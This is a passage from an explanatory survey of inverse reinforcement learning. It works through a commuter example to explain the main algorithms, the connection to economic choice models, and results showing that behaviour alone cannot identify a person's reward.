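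Dividing one road's probability by the other's cancels the denominator and leaves

$$\beta\,(Q_{\text{scenic}} - Q_{\text{fast}}) = \ln(0.73/0.27) \approx 1.$$

If the commuter's sensitivity is 1, the scenic road is worth about 1 unit more. If it is 2, the scenic road is worth about 0.5 more, because a more sensitive chooser needs a smaller difference to produce the same split. The choices determine only the product of the sensitivity and the difference in worth. They also don't show how good either road is in itself, which is a mild case of the wider problem that many rewards fit the same behaviour.

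Trade-offs are easier to recover. Suppose roadworks add five minutes to the scenic road and the commuter now takes it on only 62% of trips. The log-odds of choosing it fall from about 1 to 0.49, or roughly 0.1 per added minute, so the scenic road's original advantage was worth about ten minutes of driving. This estimate is the same for any sensitivity $\beta$, because $\beta$ multiplies the minutes and the scenery alike.

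### The widest margin

The earliest algorithms did without Boltzmann rationality. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, began with the case in which the learner knows the person's entire policy and the policy is optimal. Write $R$ for the list of rewards of all the states, $P_\pi$ for the table of transition probabilities under the person's policy, and $P_a$ for the same table if the person took action $a$ everywhere. The value of each state under the policy is then $V = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the test for a candidate reward from the fact that an optimal action must lead to next states at least as valuable as any other action would:

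$$(P_\pi - P_a)\,(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

These inequalities are linear in $R$, so a computer can search the rewards that satisfy them. But a reward of zero everywhere always satisfies them, because it makes every behaviour equally good. Ng and Russell therefore looked for the reward under which the observed actions were better than the next-best ones by the widest margin. They also subtracted from this margin a penalty proportional to $\sum_s |R(s)|$, which favours rewards that are small and are zero in most states.

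If a commuter takes the scenic road every day, the margin widens as the scenic road's reward rises and the fast road's falls. Unless the penalty reduces both rewards to zero, they end up at the limits the programmer set, so we can't learn anything about the commuter from their size. If the commuter takes the scenic road on 73% of days, no reward gives the observed behaviour any margin.

### Doing as well as the expert

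Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave up on finding the true reward and aimed only to perform as well under it as the person did. Their example was motorway driving, which trades off speed, following distance, lane changes and much else. Although they could drive, they doubted that they could write down a reward for driving well. They assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of known features, $r(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, with unknown weights $w$. A policy's expected return is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, where

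$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbf{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\Big|\, \pi\Big]$$

is its *feature expectations*, the discounted amount of each feature it collects. If the machine's feature expectations are within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's, its return is within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's too, for any weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. So the machine never needs to know the weights. The algorithm runs as follows:

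1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy in the collection so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is below $\varepsilon$, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

The designer can then pick an acceptable policy from the collection by hand, or mix several at random. For the commuter, the collection would contain "always scenic" and "always fast", and a mixture that used the scenic policy on 73% of trips would match the commuter's feature expectations exactly. The mixture would do as well as the commuter under the commuter's own reward function, though the designer still wouldn't know what that function was.

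Abbeel and Ng proved that the algorithm stops, and that with $k$ features it needs at most

$$m = \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2} \ln \frac{2k}{\delta}$$

demonstrations to succeed with probability $1 - \delta$. With five features, a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible return and 95% confidence, that comes to about 5,300. The figure is a worst-case guarantee, so easier problems may need far fewer. If the features leave out something the person cares about, performance falls roughly in proportion to what is missing.

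### A distribution over rewards

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stopped looking for a single answer. They started with a prior distribution $P(R)$ over rewards and updated it on each observed action, using Boltzmann rationality as the behavioural model:

$$P(R \mid \text{data}) \propto P(R)\, \exp\Big(\beta \sum_i Q^*(s_i, a_i; R)\Big),$$

leaving out a normalising factor for each choice. $Q^*$ is the return from taking the action and behaving optimally afterwards. Suppose a learner starts with even odds between "the roads are equally good" and "the scenic road is worth 1 more", with sensitivity 1. After 11 days, 8 of them on the scenic road, the odds are about 3 to 1 for the scenic road. After 100 days, 73 of them scenic, they are about 59,000 to 1. Ng and Russell's method would treat the two records alike if the majority choice stood in for the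 policy.

The prior also lets the programmer include background knowledge, for example that most states carry no reward or that a few are goals. Ramachandran and Amir proved that Ng and Russell's algorithm is equivalent to picking the most probable reward under one such prior, when the policy is fully known and optimal. They also showed that a machine minimises its expected loss by planning with the average of the plausible rewards, so it doesn't have to weigh each candidate separately. In simulated tasks with 10 to 1,000 states, their method estimated the true rewards of two kinds of imperfect agent more accurately than Ng and Russell's did. The agents were computer programs, however, and one kind was a reinforcement learner stopped before it had finished learning.

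Oddly, $Q^*$ assumes optimal behaviour from the next step on. The model allows a driver to take a wrong turn at this junction, but calculates the value of each turn as if the driver would make no mistakes at later junctions.

### The least committed explanation

Matching feature expectations also doesn't identify a single pattern of behaviour, because many patterns can have the same feature expectations. Suppose the commuter has four roads: one with trees and a toll, one with only trees, one with only a toll, and one with neither. If half the trips have trees and half have a toll, the commuter could be alternating between the road with both and the road with neither, or between the trees-only and toll-only roads.

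Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolved this by choosing the distribution over paths with the greatest entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Here that means using each road a quarter of the time, since nothing in the totals suggests that trees and tolls go together. In general, when actions have certain results, the probability of a path $\zeta$ is

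$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)},$$

where $f_\zeta$ counts the features along the path, $\theta$ holds the reward weights and $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is Boltzmann rationality applied to whole paths. The best weights are those that make the demonstrated paths most probable, and the direction in which to adjust them is the gradient

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta \mid \theta)\, f_\zeta,$$

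or observed feature counts minus the counts the model expects. For the commuter with two roads, let $\theta$ be the extra reward for the scenic one, starting at 0. The model predicts 50% scenic trips, the record shows 73%, and the gradient is 0.23. A full step raises $\theta$ to 0.23 and the prediction to 56%, leaving a gap of 0.17. The updates shrink until $\theta$ reaches about 1 and the prediction 73%. At that point the feature counts match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies here too.

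A city has too many routes for a computer to list, so Ziebart and colleagues worked backwards from the destination, summing the exponentiated rewards of all routes there from each junction. These sums give the probability of each turn. A forward pass from the starting point then uses those probabilities to calculate the expected traffic on each road, and hence the expected features.

Spreading probability over whole paths removed a bias in the earlier Boltzmann models, which spread it turn by turn. If three equally good routes connect two places, and two of them share their first turning, the turn-by-turn model gives those two 25% each and the third 50%, and it can give different figures for the journey home. The path model gives each route a third. But if the commuter's scenic road splits to pass a pond on either side, the path model counts two scenic paths and predicts 84% scenic trips,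 although the split changes nothing that matters. The turn-by-turn model would stay at 73%. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) describes corrections for overlapping routes, which transport researchers developed for their own choice models.

When an action's results are uncertain, entropy over paths includes the randomness of the world, which biases the model towards taking risks. Rawat and Rust explain that a 2010 version fixed this by using *causal entropy*, which counts only the randomness in the person's choices.

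### Twenty-five taxi drivers

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, collected over 12 weeks and 100,000 miles. They treated each of the road network's more than 300,000 segments as a state and described each route by 22 features, such as miles of motorway and numbers of hard left turns. After discarding trips that were too short, circular or noisy, they trained the models on 20% of the rest and tested them on the other 7,403. Each model predicted a trip's route from its start and destination.

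| Prediction | Average share of distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Widest-margin method | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Turn-by-turn Boltzmann model | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| Cheapest route under that model's learned costs | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% |

The 78.79% is the average share of a route's distance that was predicted correctly, so Rawat and Rust overstate the result when they describe it as correctly predicting nearly 80% of paths. Only about half the routes were predicted almost correctly. Always predicting the fastest route already matches much of the distance, and learning a reward improved the average match by about 3 to 6 percentage points, depending on the method.

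The learned weights can be interpreted, though. Expressed as driving time, each extra road segment added a penalty of 1.4 seconds beyond those for its length and type, which slightly penalised routes made of many short streets. The method used a single set of weights for all 25 drivers, so it recovered something like the preferences of an average driver.

### Economists had the same model

Economists had been solving much the same problem since the 1980s, under the name *dynamic discrete choice*. In 1987 John Rust, co-author of the 2026 survey, used such a model to study how Harold Zurcher decided when to replace bus engines. In these models, a person always picks the best option, but each option's reward includes a part that the researcher can't see, $\varepsilon(a)$, which changes from one occasion to the next. The commuter would then take the fast road on 27% of days because of unseen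 factors such as an early meeting or a bad night's sleep.

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models coincide. If the hidden parts follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right), the probability that option $a$ comes out on top is exactly the Boltzmann formula. In maximum-entropy IRL, the person instead receives a bonus for keeping their choices varied, and the policy that maximises reward plus bonus is again the Boltzmann formula. With unit sensitivity and hidden parts that average zero, both lead to the same equation for planning ahead:

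$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbf{E}_{s'}\Big[\ln \sum_{a'} e^{Q(s',a')}\Big].$$

The logarithm of the sum replaces the usual maximum over next actions. It slightly exceeds the maximum, by an amount that depends on how close the alternatives are in value. Unlike the $Q^*$ in Bayesian IRL, this $Q$ uses the same model of choice for every future step as for the current one.

Kang concludes that records of behaviour cannot distinguish the two models. The models can still have opposite practical implications. Suppose the scenic road is worth 1 and the fast road is worth 0, and the council is considering closing the fast road. If the commuter has good private reasons for using the fast road, an average day with both roads open is worth $\ln(e^1 + e^0) \approx 1.31$, so closing it lowers that value by 0.31. If the fast days are simply mistakes, an average day with both roads open is worth 0.73,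 so the closure raises that value by 0.27. A machine built to help would keep the road open in the first case and close it in the second, based on identical data. Tran and colleagues similarly warn that different readings of the randomness imply different predictions about interventions. Deciding between these readings requires a richer model of human error than Boltzmann rationality provides.

Machine-learning researchers mostly wanted the reward in order to train agents, while economists wanted it to predict responses to policies nobody had tried. Denmark's tax on new cars, for instance, had varied too little for past data to show what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust cite a 2022 model that estimated drivers' preferences and predicted that a lower car tax with a higher fuel tax would benefit most citizens, raise revenue and reduce carbon emissions.

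IRL researchers have borrowed from economics the practice of fixing one option's reward in advance and measuring the others against it. They have also borrowed a shortcut that Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller published in 1993, which estimates the choice probabilities directly and then works back to the reward, without solving a new planning problem for every guess at the reward. Economists, in turn, have borrowed ways of handling very large state spaces. For example, Karun Adusumilli and Dita Eckardt (2025) adapted temporal-difference learning, the prediction-error method used in models of dopamine, to estimate preferences without first modelling how states change.

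### From neural networks to two standard steps

The algorithms of 2000 to 2008 relied on small sets of hand-picked features, and most needed a known model of the environment. Guided Cost Learning (2016) replaced the features with a neural network and estimated the model's expected behaviour from samples. Adversarial methods then removed the need for an environment model. They train one network to distinguish the demonstrations from the machine's own behaviour, and reward the machine when the network classifies its behaviour as a demonstration. Fu and colleagues used one of these methods to recover rewards that worked in changed surroundings.

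Such training can be delicate, and recent work has looked for something simpler. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) reduces the problem to two standard tasks. The first is classification: train any model that predicts the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action from the state. Then choose an anchor, which consists of a reference policy $\mu$ and a known average reward $g(s)$ for following it in state $s$. The remaining task is to solve

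$$Q(s,a) = \ln \pi(a \mid s) - g(s) + \gamma\, \mathbf{E}_{s',\,a' \sim \mu}\big[Q(s',a')\big],$$

which takes only repeated regression. Start with $Q = 0$. For every recorded step, compute the right-hand side from the current $Q$ and the state that actually came next, then fit a model that predicts these numbers from the state and action. That model is the new $Q$, and the process repeats until it settles. The reward is

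$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \mathbf{E}_{a' \sim \mu}[Q(s,a')] + g(s).$$

The commuter makes one choice per trip, so there is no next state and $Q$ is $\ln \pi$ minus a constant. If the fast road is the anchor, with a reward of 0, the scenic road's reward is $\ln 0.73 - \ln 0.27 \approx 1$, as before.

The derivation also shows that copying people and inferring what they want are closely related. The quantity $\ln \pi(a \mid s)$ is a reward that explains the behaviour perfectly, so an accurate copy of someone's policy already contains one. As long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same, that reward gives the right difference in value between any two policies. Which of the many fitting rewards the learner has matters only when the environment changes, and the learner's answer is then only as accurate as the anchor.

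In simulations with 40 possible actions, the method's average squared error stayed below 0.5, while the error of DeepPQR, an earlier method that relied on a single anchor action, rose above 4. None of the tests used human data. The logarithm also magnifies errors about rare actions. If the commuter has never taken the motorway, a classifier might put its probability at one in a hundred or one in a million, and the implied rewards would differ by more than 9 units. The usual remedy is to set a minimum probability, which amounts to guessing how bad the untried options are.

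Another recent method, GLADIUS, which Kang developed with Hema Yoganarasimhan and Lalit Jain (2025), avoids the separate classification step but still needs an anchor. It trains one network for $Q$ and another for the expected value of what follows, and fits the observed choices and the planning equation together.

### Bigger data and untested predictions

According to Rawat and Rust, the largest published application to human behaviour is a 2024 Google Maps study that learned route preferences from 110 million trips. Its reward had 360 million parameters, compared with 22 features for the Pittsburgh taxis, and it improved the quality of route recommendations by 16 to 24%. A reward that large can't be read as a list of preferences, so in 2025 Yuebing Liang and colleagues tried training a small choice model to imitate a large one and reading the preferences from the small model.

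Researchers have also used mobile-phone records and travel surveys to infer rewards for people's daily schedules, including when and where they work, shop and stay at home. Tran and colleagues find less evidence for this approach than for inferring rewards from routes. In both cases, they find good evidence that learned rewards predict trips and schedules like those in the data, but few tests of whether they predict what people do in another city or after an actual intervention, such as a new toll.

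Some models outside transport have passed a test of this kind. Rawat and Rust cite two studies, one of them on readers of serialised fiction (2026). In both, a model estimated on the control group of a field experiment accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change. The fiction study included each chapter's text in the state and used quitting as the anchor, with a reward of zero. Quitting is a more natural anchor than most, since a reader who stops pays nothing and reads nothing more.

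Travel choices are seldom easy to interpret. Tran and colleagues imagine a parent who must drop a child at school before work and who avoids a toll road. The parent may dislike paying, or the toll road may not get them to the school in time. The parent may have no car that day, may not know about the road, or may be avoiding traffic. The parent may even have taken the toll road during a gap in the GPS record. A flexible enough reward function can fit the recorded route in all these cases by giving toll roads a low reward, and a planner who trusted it would conclude that the parent dislikes paying, whatever the real reason.

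## What behaviour alone cannot settle

More data would clear up some doubts about the parent who avoids the toll road. A longer record might show, for example, that the family had no car that week. But other doubts would remain however long anyone watched. A reward is *identifiable* if unlimited data could single it out, and the rewards behind people's behaviour usually aren't identifiable. How much this matters depends on what the learner already knows about how a person's reward turns into actions.

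### Two explanations for one walk

In the easiest case, the learner knows exactly how the person chooses and has seen enough to know their whole policy. Suppose a commuter takes one of two roads to the office each morning. The main road goes straight there, which the commuter values at 2. The park road has no value to them in itself, but it leads to a café, from which they can only continue to the office. They value arriving with a coffee at 3. The morning's rewards end at the office. With a discount factor of 0.9, the main road returns 2 and the park road returns 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. A Boltzmann-rational commuter with a sensitivity of 1 would take the park road on 67% of mornings.

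*Potential shaping* changes this reward without changing the behaviour. Give each state $s$ any number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and add

$$\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for every step from $s$ to $s'$. Here the café gets a potential of 10, and home and the office get 0.

| Step | Original reward | Added by shaping | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road, home to office | 2 | 0 | 2 |
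| Park road, home to café | 0 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9 |
| Café to office | 3 | −10 | −7 |

The new reward describes someone who loves the walk through the park and hates leaving the café. For this person the park road returns 9 + 0.9 × (−7) = 2.7, as before, so they also take it on 67% of mornings. Shaping adds 9 to the reward on the way to the café and subtracts 10 one step later, and these cancel because the later 10 is discounted to 9. In general, shaping changes the return of every route from a state $s$ by the same amount, $-\Phi(s)$, so it doesn't change how those routes compare.

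Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of shaping if the steps go on for ever. If they end at the office, the longer route collects the constant more times. Multiplying every reward by a positive number makes no difference to a commuter who always takes the best road, but it can change how often a Boltzmann-rational commuter takes each one. Doubling the rewards raises that commuter's share of mornings on the park route to 80%, so a learner that knows the commuter's sensitivity would detect the change.

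Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much freedom is left when a person follows the maximum-entropy model. Pick any number $v(s)$ for the value of being in each state. Exactly one reward then produces both those values and the observed policy:

$$r(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\ln \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\, \mathbf{E}_{s'}[v(s')].$$

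If $v$ is zero everywhere and $\beta$ is 1, this is the reward $\ln \pi(a \mid s)$, which any accurate copy of a policy contains. A task with 100 states and four actions has 400 unknown rewards. The policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state add up to 1. The other 100 are the values of the states, and behaviour provides no direct evidence about them. The basic difficulty is separating what a person enjoys now from what they expect to enjoy later.

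Skalse and Abate proved in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that all the rewards that fit a Boltzmann-rational policy rank every possible policy in the same order, so the ambiguity between them doesn't matter while the environment stays the same. The behaviour of a person who always acts optimally reveals less. It shows which policy is best but, except in trivial cases, not how the others rank, which a machine would need to know if the best one became unavailable.

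### When the café closes

Suppose the café shuts down and the park road now runs straight to the office. Under the original reward, the park road is worth 0 and the main road 2, so a navigation app using this reward would send the commuter down the main road. Under the shaped reward, the park road is worth 9, because the later step that subtracted the 10 no longer exists. The two rewards always led to the same choices before the change but now lead to opposite ones, and the app could not have learned from the old data which reward was right.

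Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping is harmless under any transition probabilities when rewards depend on where a step leads as well as on the action. But even if the app had used such rewards, the data would have put no limits on the reward for walking from home to the office by the park road while the café was open, because the commuter never did that.

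Rewards that depend on the outcome also introduce an ambiguity that Skalse and Abate call *S′-redistribution*. A learner can move reward between the possible outcomes of an action as long as the average stays the same. In their example, a robot on a slippery grid tries to go right and moves straight right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each outcome averages 1, and so does a reward of −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. If the floor dries and the robot always moves straight, going right earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

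A change in patience can have the same effect. If the café's potential is −100 instead of 10, the reward is −90 for the park road and 103 for the last step, and the commuter still takes the park road on 67% of mornings. But if the discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.89, the park road returns 1.67 under this reward and 2.67 under the original, while the main road returns 2 under both, so the two rewards now favour different roads. Skalse and Abate proved that any change in the transition probabilities, however slight, has this kind of effect. So does any change in the discount factor, unless actions make no difference to what happens next. The rewards that fit the old behaviour always include some that are almost exact opposites in the new environment.

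These are worst cases. The example used rewards of −90 and 103 to explain someone whose real rewards were 0 and 3, and a learner biased towards small numbers would never have chosen them. Skalse and Abate accept that a learner can do much better if people's rewards tend to be simple and the learner searches for simple ones. The risk is still practical, since Fu and colleagues found in simulations that learned rewards could fail when the surroundings changed.

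### Watching the same person elsewhere

Watching the commuter for a few mornings after the café closes would also be enough to tell which motive they have. If they take the park road for the coffee, they will then choose the main road on 88% of mornings, whereas if they love the park, they will take the park road on 99.9%.

Cao and colleagues proved that two sufficiently different environments reveal the reward up to a constant, and that one environment can do so if the learner sees behaviour under two discount factors. The learner must know the complete policy in each case, as well as the transition probabilities, the discount factors and the person's sensitivity. What counts as sufficiently different has an exact answer. A false reward can survive both sets of observations only if it differs from the true one by shaping in each environment, with potentials $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$ that satisfy

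$$\gamma_1 \mathbf{E}_1[\Phi_1(s')] - \Phi_1(s) = \gamma_2 \mathbf{E}_2[\Phi_2(s')] - \Phi_2(s)$$

for every state and action. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) turns this into a test that is both necessary and sufficient. With $n$ states, the equations have $2n$ unknowns, and the reward is identifiable up to a constant if their matrix has rank $2n - 1$. The test needs only the transition probabilities and discount factors, so a designer can run it before watching anyone. The same work gives conditions under which a learner can find the best policy for a new environment without having identified the reward.

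All these results assume the reward stays the same while the surroundings change, which isn't always true of people. A commuter who walks to work hungry one month and well fed the next may want different things from the café. Using two discount factors would be even harder, because it would probably mean finding two people who want exactly the same things but differ in patience by a known amount.

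Another remedy is to restrict the form of the reward. One way is to fix the reward of an anchor action in every state, which supplies the one number per state that behaviour doesn't determine. Kang credits this approach to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002). Another way is to let the reward depend only on the state, which Cao and colleagues show is enough under certain conditions. In the commuter example, this second restriction implies that a step spent at the café is worth 0.78 more than one spent at the office. It doesn't determine the reward for being at home, because both roads start there. It also gets the commuter's reason wrong, since a reward based only on location can't represent a wish to arrive with a coffee.

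### Choosing where to watch

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked what a learner could find out by choosing the environments itself. If it can set any transition probabilities on a fixed set of states and actions, it can recover the reward as fully as theory allows with a small, logarithmic number of experiments. Real environments, such as a commuter's city, can't be redesigned at will, so they also considered a learner that must choose from a fixed list of environments. In that case, picking the most informative environment each time is close to the best strategy.

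Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a method of this kind with guarantees about how many demonstrations it needs. It suits a robotics laboratory or a driving simulator, where changing the friction of an object or the state of the road is cheap and a skilled demonstrator is expensive. The method has three steps:

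1. Go through the available environments in turn, collecting demonstrations, until the estimate of the reward is reliable.
2. For each environment, use the estimate to calculate how strongly the demonstrator's behaviour there would respond to a change in each part of the reward.
3. Ask for the next demonstration in the environment that would reveal most about the parts still in doubt, update the estimate and return to step 2.

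After $N$ demonstrations, the shortfall of a policy trained on the learned reward in an environment $P$ is, leaving out logarithms, at most of the order of

$$\frac{d_\star d_U}{N} + g_\perp(P)\,B^2.$$

Here $d_U$ is the number of independent parts of the reward that the available environments can reveal, $d_\star$ is a similar count adjusted for noise, and $B$ is the upper limit on the size of the reward's weights. The term $g_\perp(P)$ measures how much behaviour in $P$ depends on parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal. More demonstrations shrink the first term but not the second. Only a better list of environments can reduce the second.

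Villin and colleagues tested the method on sets of 100 small mazes, each with three goals of different value, using a program as the demonstrator. Without step 1, actively choosing the mazes gave as good a reward after 20 demonstrations as taking them in turn did after 100. With step 1 included, the method needed about 60 demonstrations to catch up with the version that skipped it. The learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. A demonstrator that can't reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that the rest of the floor is all worth the same. The closed café was informative for a similar reason.

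In another experiment, they trained on 100 demonstrations from a varied set of ten environments and measured the worst shortfall in 1,000 new ones. It was 0.126 when the learner chose among the environments and 0.196 when it took them in turn. With only one training environment, a learned reward did worse (0.244) than a cloned policy (0.200). The usual claim that rewards transfer better than copied behaviour therefore seems to depend on the learner having seen the demonstrator in varied conditions.

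The guarantees hold only if the reward is a weighted sum of known features and the demonstrator follows the maximum-entropy model with a known sensitivity. The error grows in proportion to how far the demonstrator's behaviour departs from that model.

### Predicting an agent whose goal is known

Knowing an agent's goal isn't always enough to predict what it will do in new conditions, because its choices also depend on how it believes the world works. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculated how much an observer can infer. They assume the observer can see the agent's actions, their results and the utility the agent gets. They also assume that the agent maximises expected utility according to an internal model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's actions in the original environment.

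Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In 40% of past patients, blood pressure was at a certain level. Among them, everyone given A recovered, as did half of those given B. The hospital now wants to use the system on patients who take a second drug that holds everyone's blood pressure at that level. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond at that level, so the AI's model could assign them any recovery rate. Across all patients, the modelled recovery rate could therefore be anywhere from 40% to 100% for A and from 20% to 80% for B. These ranges overlap, so an observer can't rule out either choice.

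If 90% of past patients had that blood pressure, with the same recovery rates, the ranges would be 90–100% for A and 45–55% for B. The observer could then be sure that the AI would not choose B. Prediction works when the new conditions were already common in the past, and watching the AI in several environments narrows the ranges further. But if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not what, the observer cannot use its past behaviour to rule out any choice.

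The observer in this example could see the utility. Bellot and colleagues also consider an agent that has come to pursue a hidden stand-in for it. If the stand-in is known to have a close statistical link to the utility, the observer can still derive useful limits, though wider ones, but with no known link the observer can derive none. Anyone trying to learn a person's values is in a similar position, because nobody can observe a person's reward directly.

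### Any reward fits any behaviour

The commuter's two rewards were hard to tell apart even for a learner that knew how the commuter made choices. Real learners don't know how people make choices, and people make systematic mistakes as well as random ones. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what happens when the learner has to infer the reward and the way of choosing together.

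They treat a person as a reward $R$ plus a *planner* $p$, a function that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. The learner sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$. To rule out limited data as the source of difficulty, they assume that the learner knows this policy perfectly. It could then predict what the person would do in any situation, so it would learn nothing more by watching for longer.

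Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof simply chooses the planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the observed policy. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward. Observing behaviour in more environments no longer helps, because a planner can produce any behaviour in those too. They also include a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues on how badly a machine can do when it doesn't know the reward. Whatever policy it follows, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half the largest possible.

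Three explanations are especially easy to construct. Suppose a woman stops at the café every morning.

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about her |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: puts out her actual behaviour, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She doesn't care about anything |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She is never wrong |
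| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She is always wrong |

All three explanations predict her behaviour perfectly. A machine that accepted the indifferent explanation would have no reason to help her with anything, while one that accepted the anti-greedy explanation would try to keep her out of the café.

### Why simplicity doesn't exclude them

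Armstrong and Mindermann show that these three pairs are among the simplest explanations available, measuring simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, or shortest program length. The pairs may seem contrived, but the preference for simple explanations that scientists use to reject contrived ones does not rule them out.

Suppose the shortest program for the woman's behaviour is a million bits long. Any planner and reward that explain her behaviour can be turned into a program for it by adding one instruction, "apply the planner to the reward". If that instruction takes 100 bits, no explanation can be shorter than 999,900 bits. Each of the three pairs consists of the million-bit program plus a short addition, such as "give 1 if this is what she would do". If the addition also takes 100 bits, none of the pairs is longer than 1,000,100 bits, so all three are within 200 bits of the shortest possible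 explanation.

A similar argument applies to sensible explanations. If we take the most sensible planner and reward anyone could propose and reverse both, the planner pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives, so the two reversals cancel and the behaviour is the same. The reversed program is only slightly longer, so favouring simpler explanations barely helps to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

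The proof depends on the programming language, because the language determines how long the extra instructions are. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if the conversions add no more than some small number of bits. The result fails in a language rigged to encode the correct planner and reward as a single character, but nobody could build that language without already knowing which planner and reward are correct. What makes a language reasonable in general is an open question.

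The language also affects whether simplicity favours a reward or its opposite. Under the usual formal version of Occam's razor, each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability. If reversing a reward's signs adds only 10 bits, the prior odds favour the original by 1,024 to 1. But this preference depends on which of the two rewards the language happens to express more briefly, which has nothing to do with the person.

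Other measures of simplicity do no better. Counting running time as well as length penalises the greedy pair if its planner works out what the woman would do separately for each action it compares, but a planner that recognises this kind of reward can run her policy just once. Limiting only the planner's complexity, or only the reward's, still allows at least one of the three pairs. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but it would allow others that divide the behaviour between them in some arbitrary proportion.

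The theorem shows that bad explanations are about as short as any explanation can be. Armstrong and Mindermann argue well that good ones are longer, but this is only a conjecture. A good explanation has to include how large the person's mistakes are in every kind of situation, and behaviour alone doesn't reveal which actions were mistakes. They also point out that people have tried for thousands of years to find a simple rule for telling which actions are mistakes, without success.

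They conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, assumptions about the reward or the planner that observation can't supply. They compare this to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. They consider Boltzmann rationality, one such assumption, too strong because it treats every mistake as random, and simplicity alone too weak. They hope that a modest assumption between the two will be enough.

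### Could brains or other people supply the assumptions?

One reply is that a learner can use evidence from the person's brain as well as their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example that supports this. Alice is playing poker with Bob and calls, meaning that she matches his bet and they compare cards. She may want his money and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think from his confident manner that he will win. The two rewards are exact opposites, yet both lead her to call. If Alice were a program, reading the code would show which reward she has. The code would either estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above a half, or estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it is below a half.

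The code settles the question only because the programmer gave the variables names like "cards" and "chance of winning". A brain has no such labels, so a scientist has to work out what each signal stands for. Neuroscientists have found dopamine neurons that track prediction errors, which is good evidence against the indifferent planner, since a brain that ignored reward would have little use for them. But several signals in the brain could count as the reward, including wanting and liking, and someone would still have to tell a machine which to serve.

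Another version of the reply is that biology might reveal the planner if people's apparent mistakes were good uses of limited brainpower in the environments where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that finding the planner this way would be extremely hard in practice. The approach also assumes that people aim for roughly what evolution selects for, which they don't.

A better reply is that people regularly infer what others want, and often agree. People who see a man walk into a glass door conclude that he did it by accident. The theorem applies to human observers as well as machines, so people must share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann draw this conclusion themselves. A machine could learn these assumptions by asking people which actions were mistakes, or by reading what people have written about one another.

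Relying on what people say about mistakes still requires a normative assumption, because what people say is also behaviour. Even a lifetime of sincere-sounding testimony is consistent with an anti-greedy planner, under which a person always says the opposite of what they want. But that people's shared judgements about mistakes are mostly right is a far smaller assumption than a full theory of human irrationality, and few people would object to it. It is enough to rule out all three degenerate explanations.

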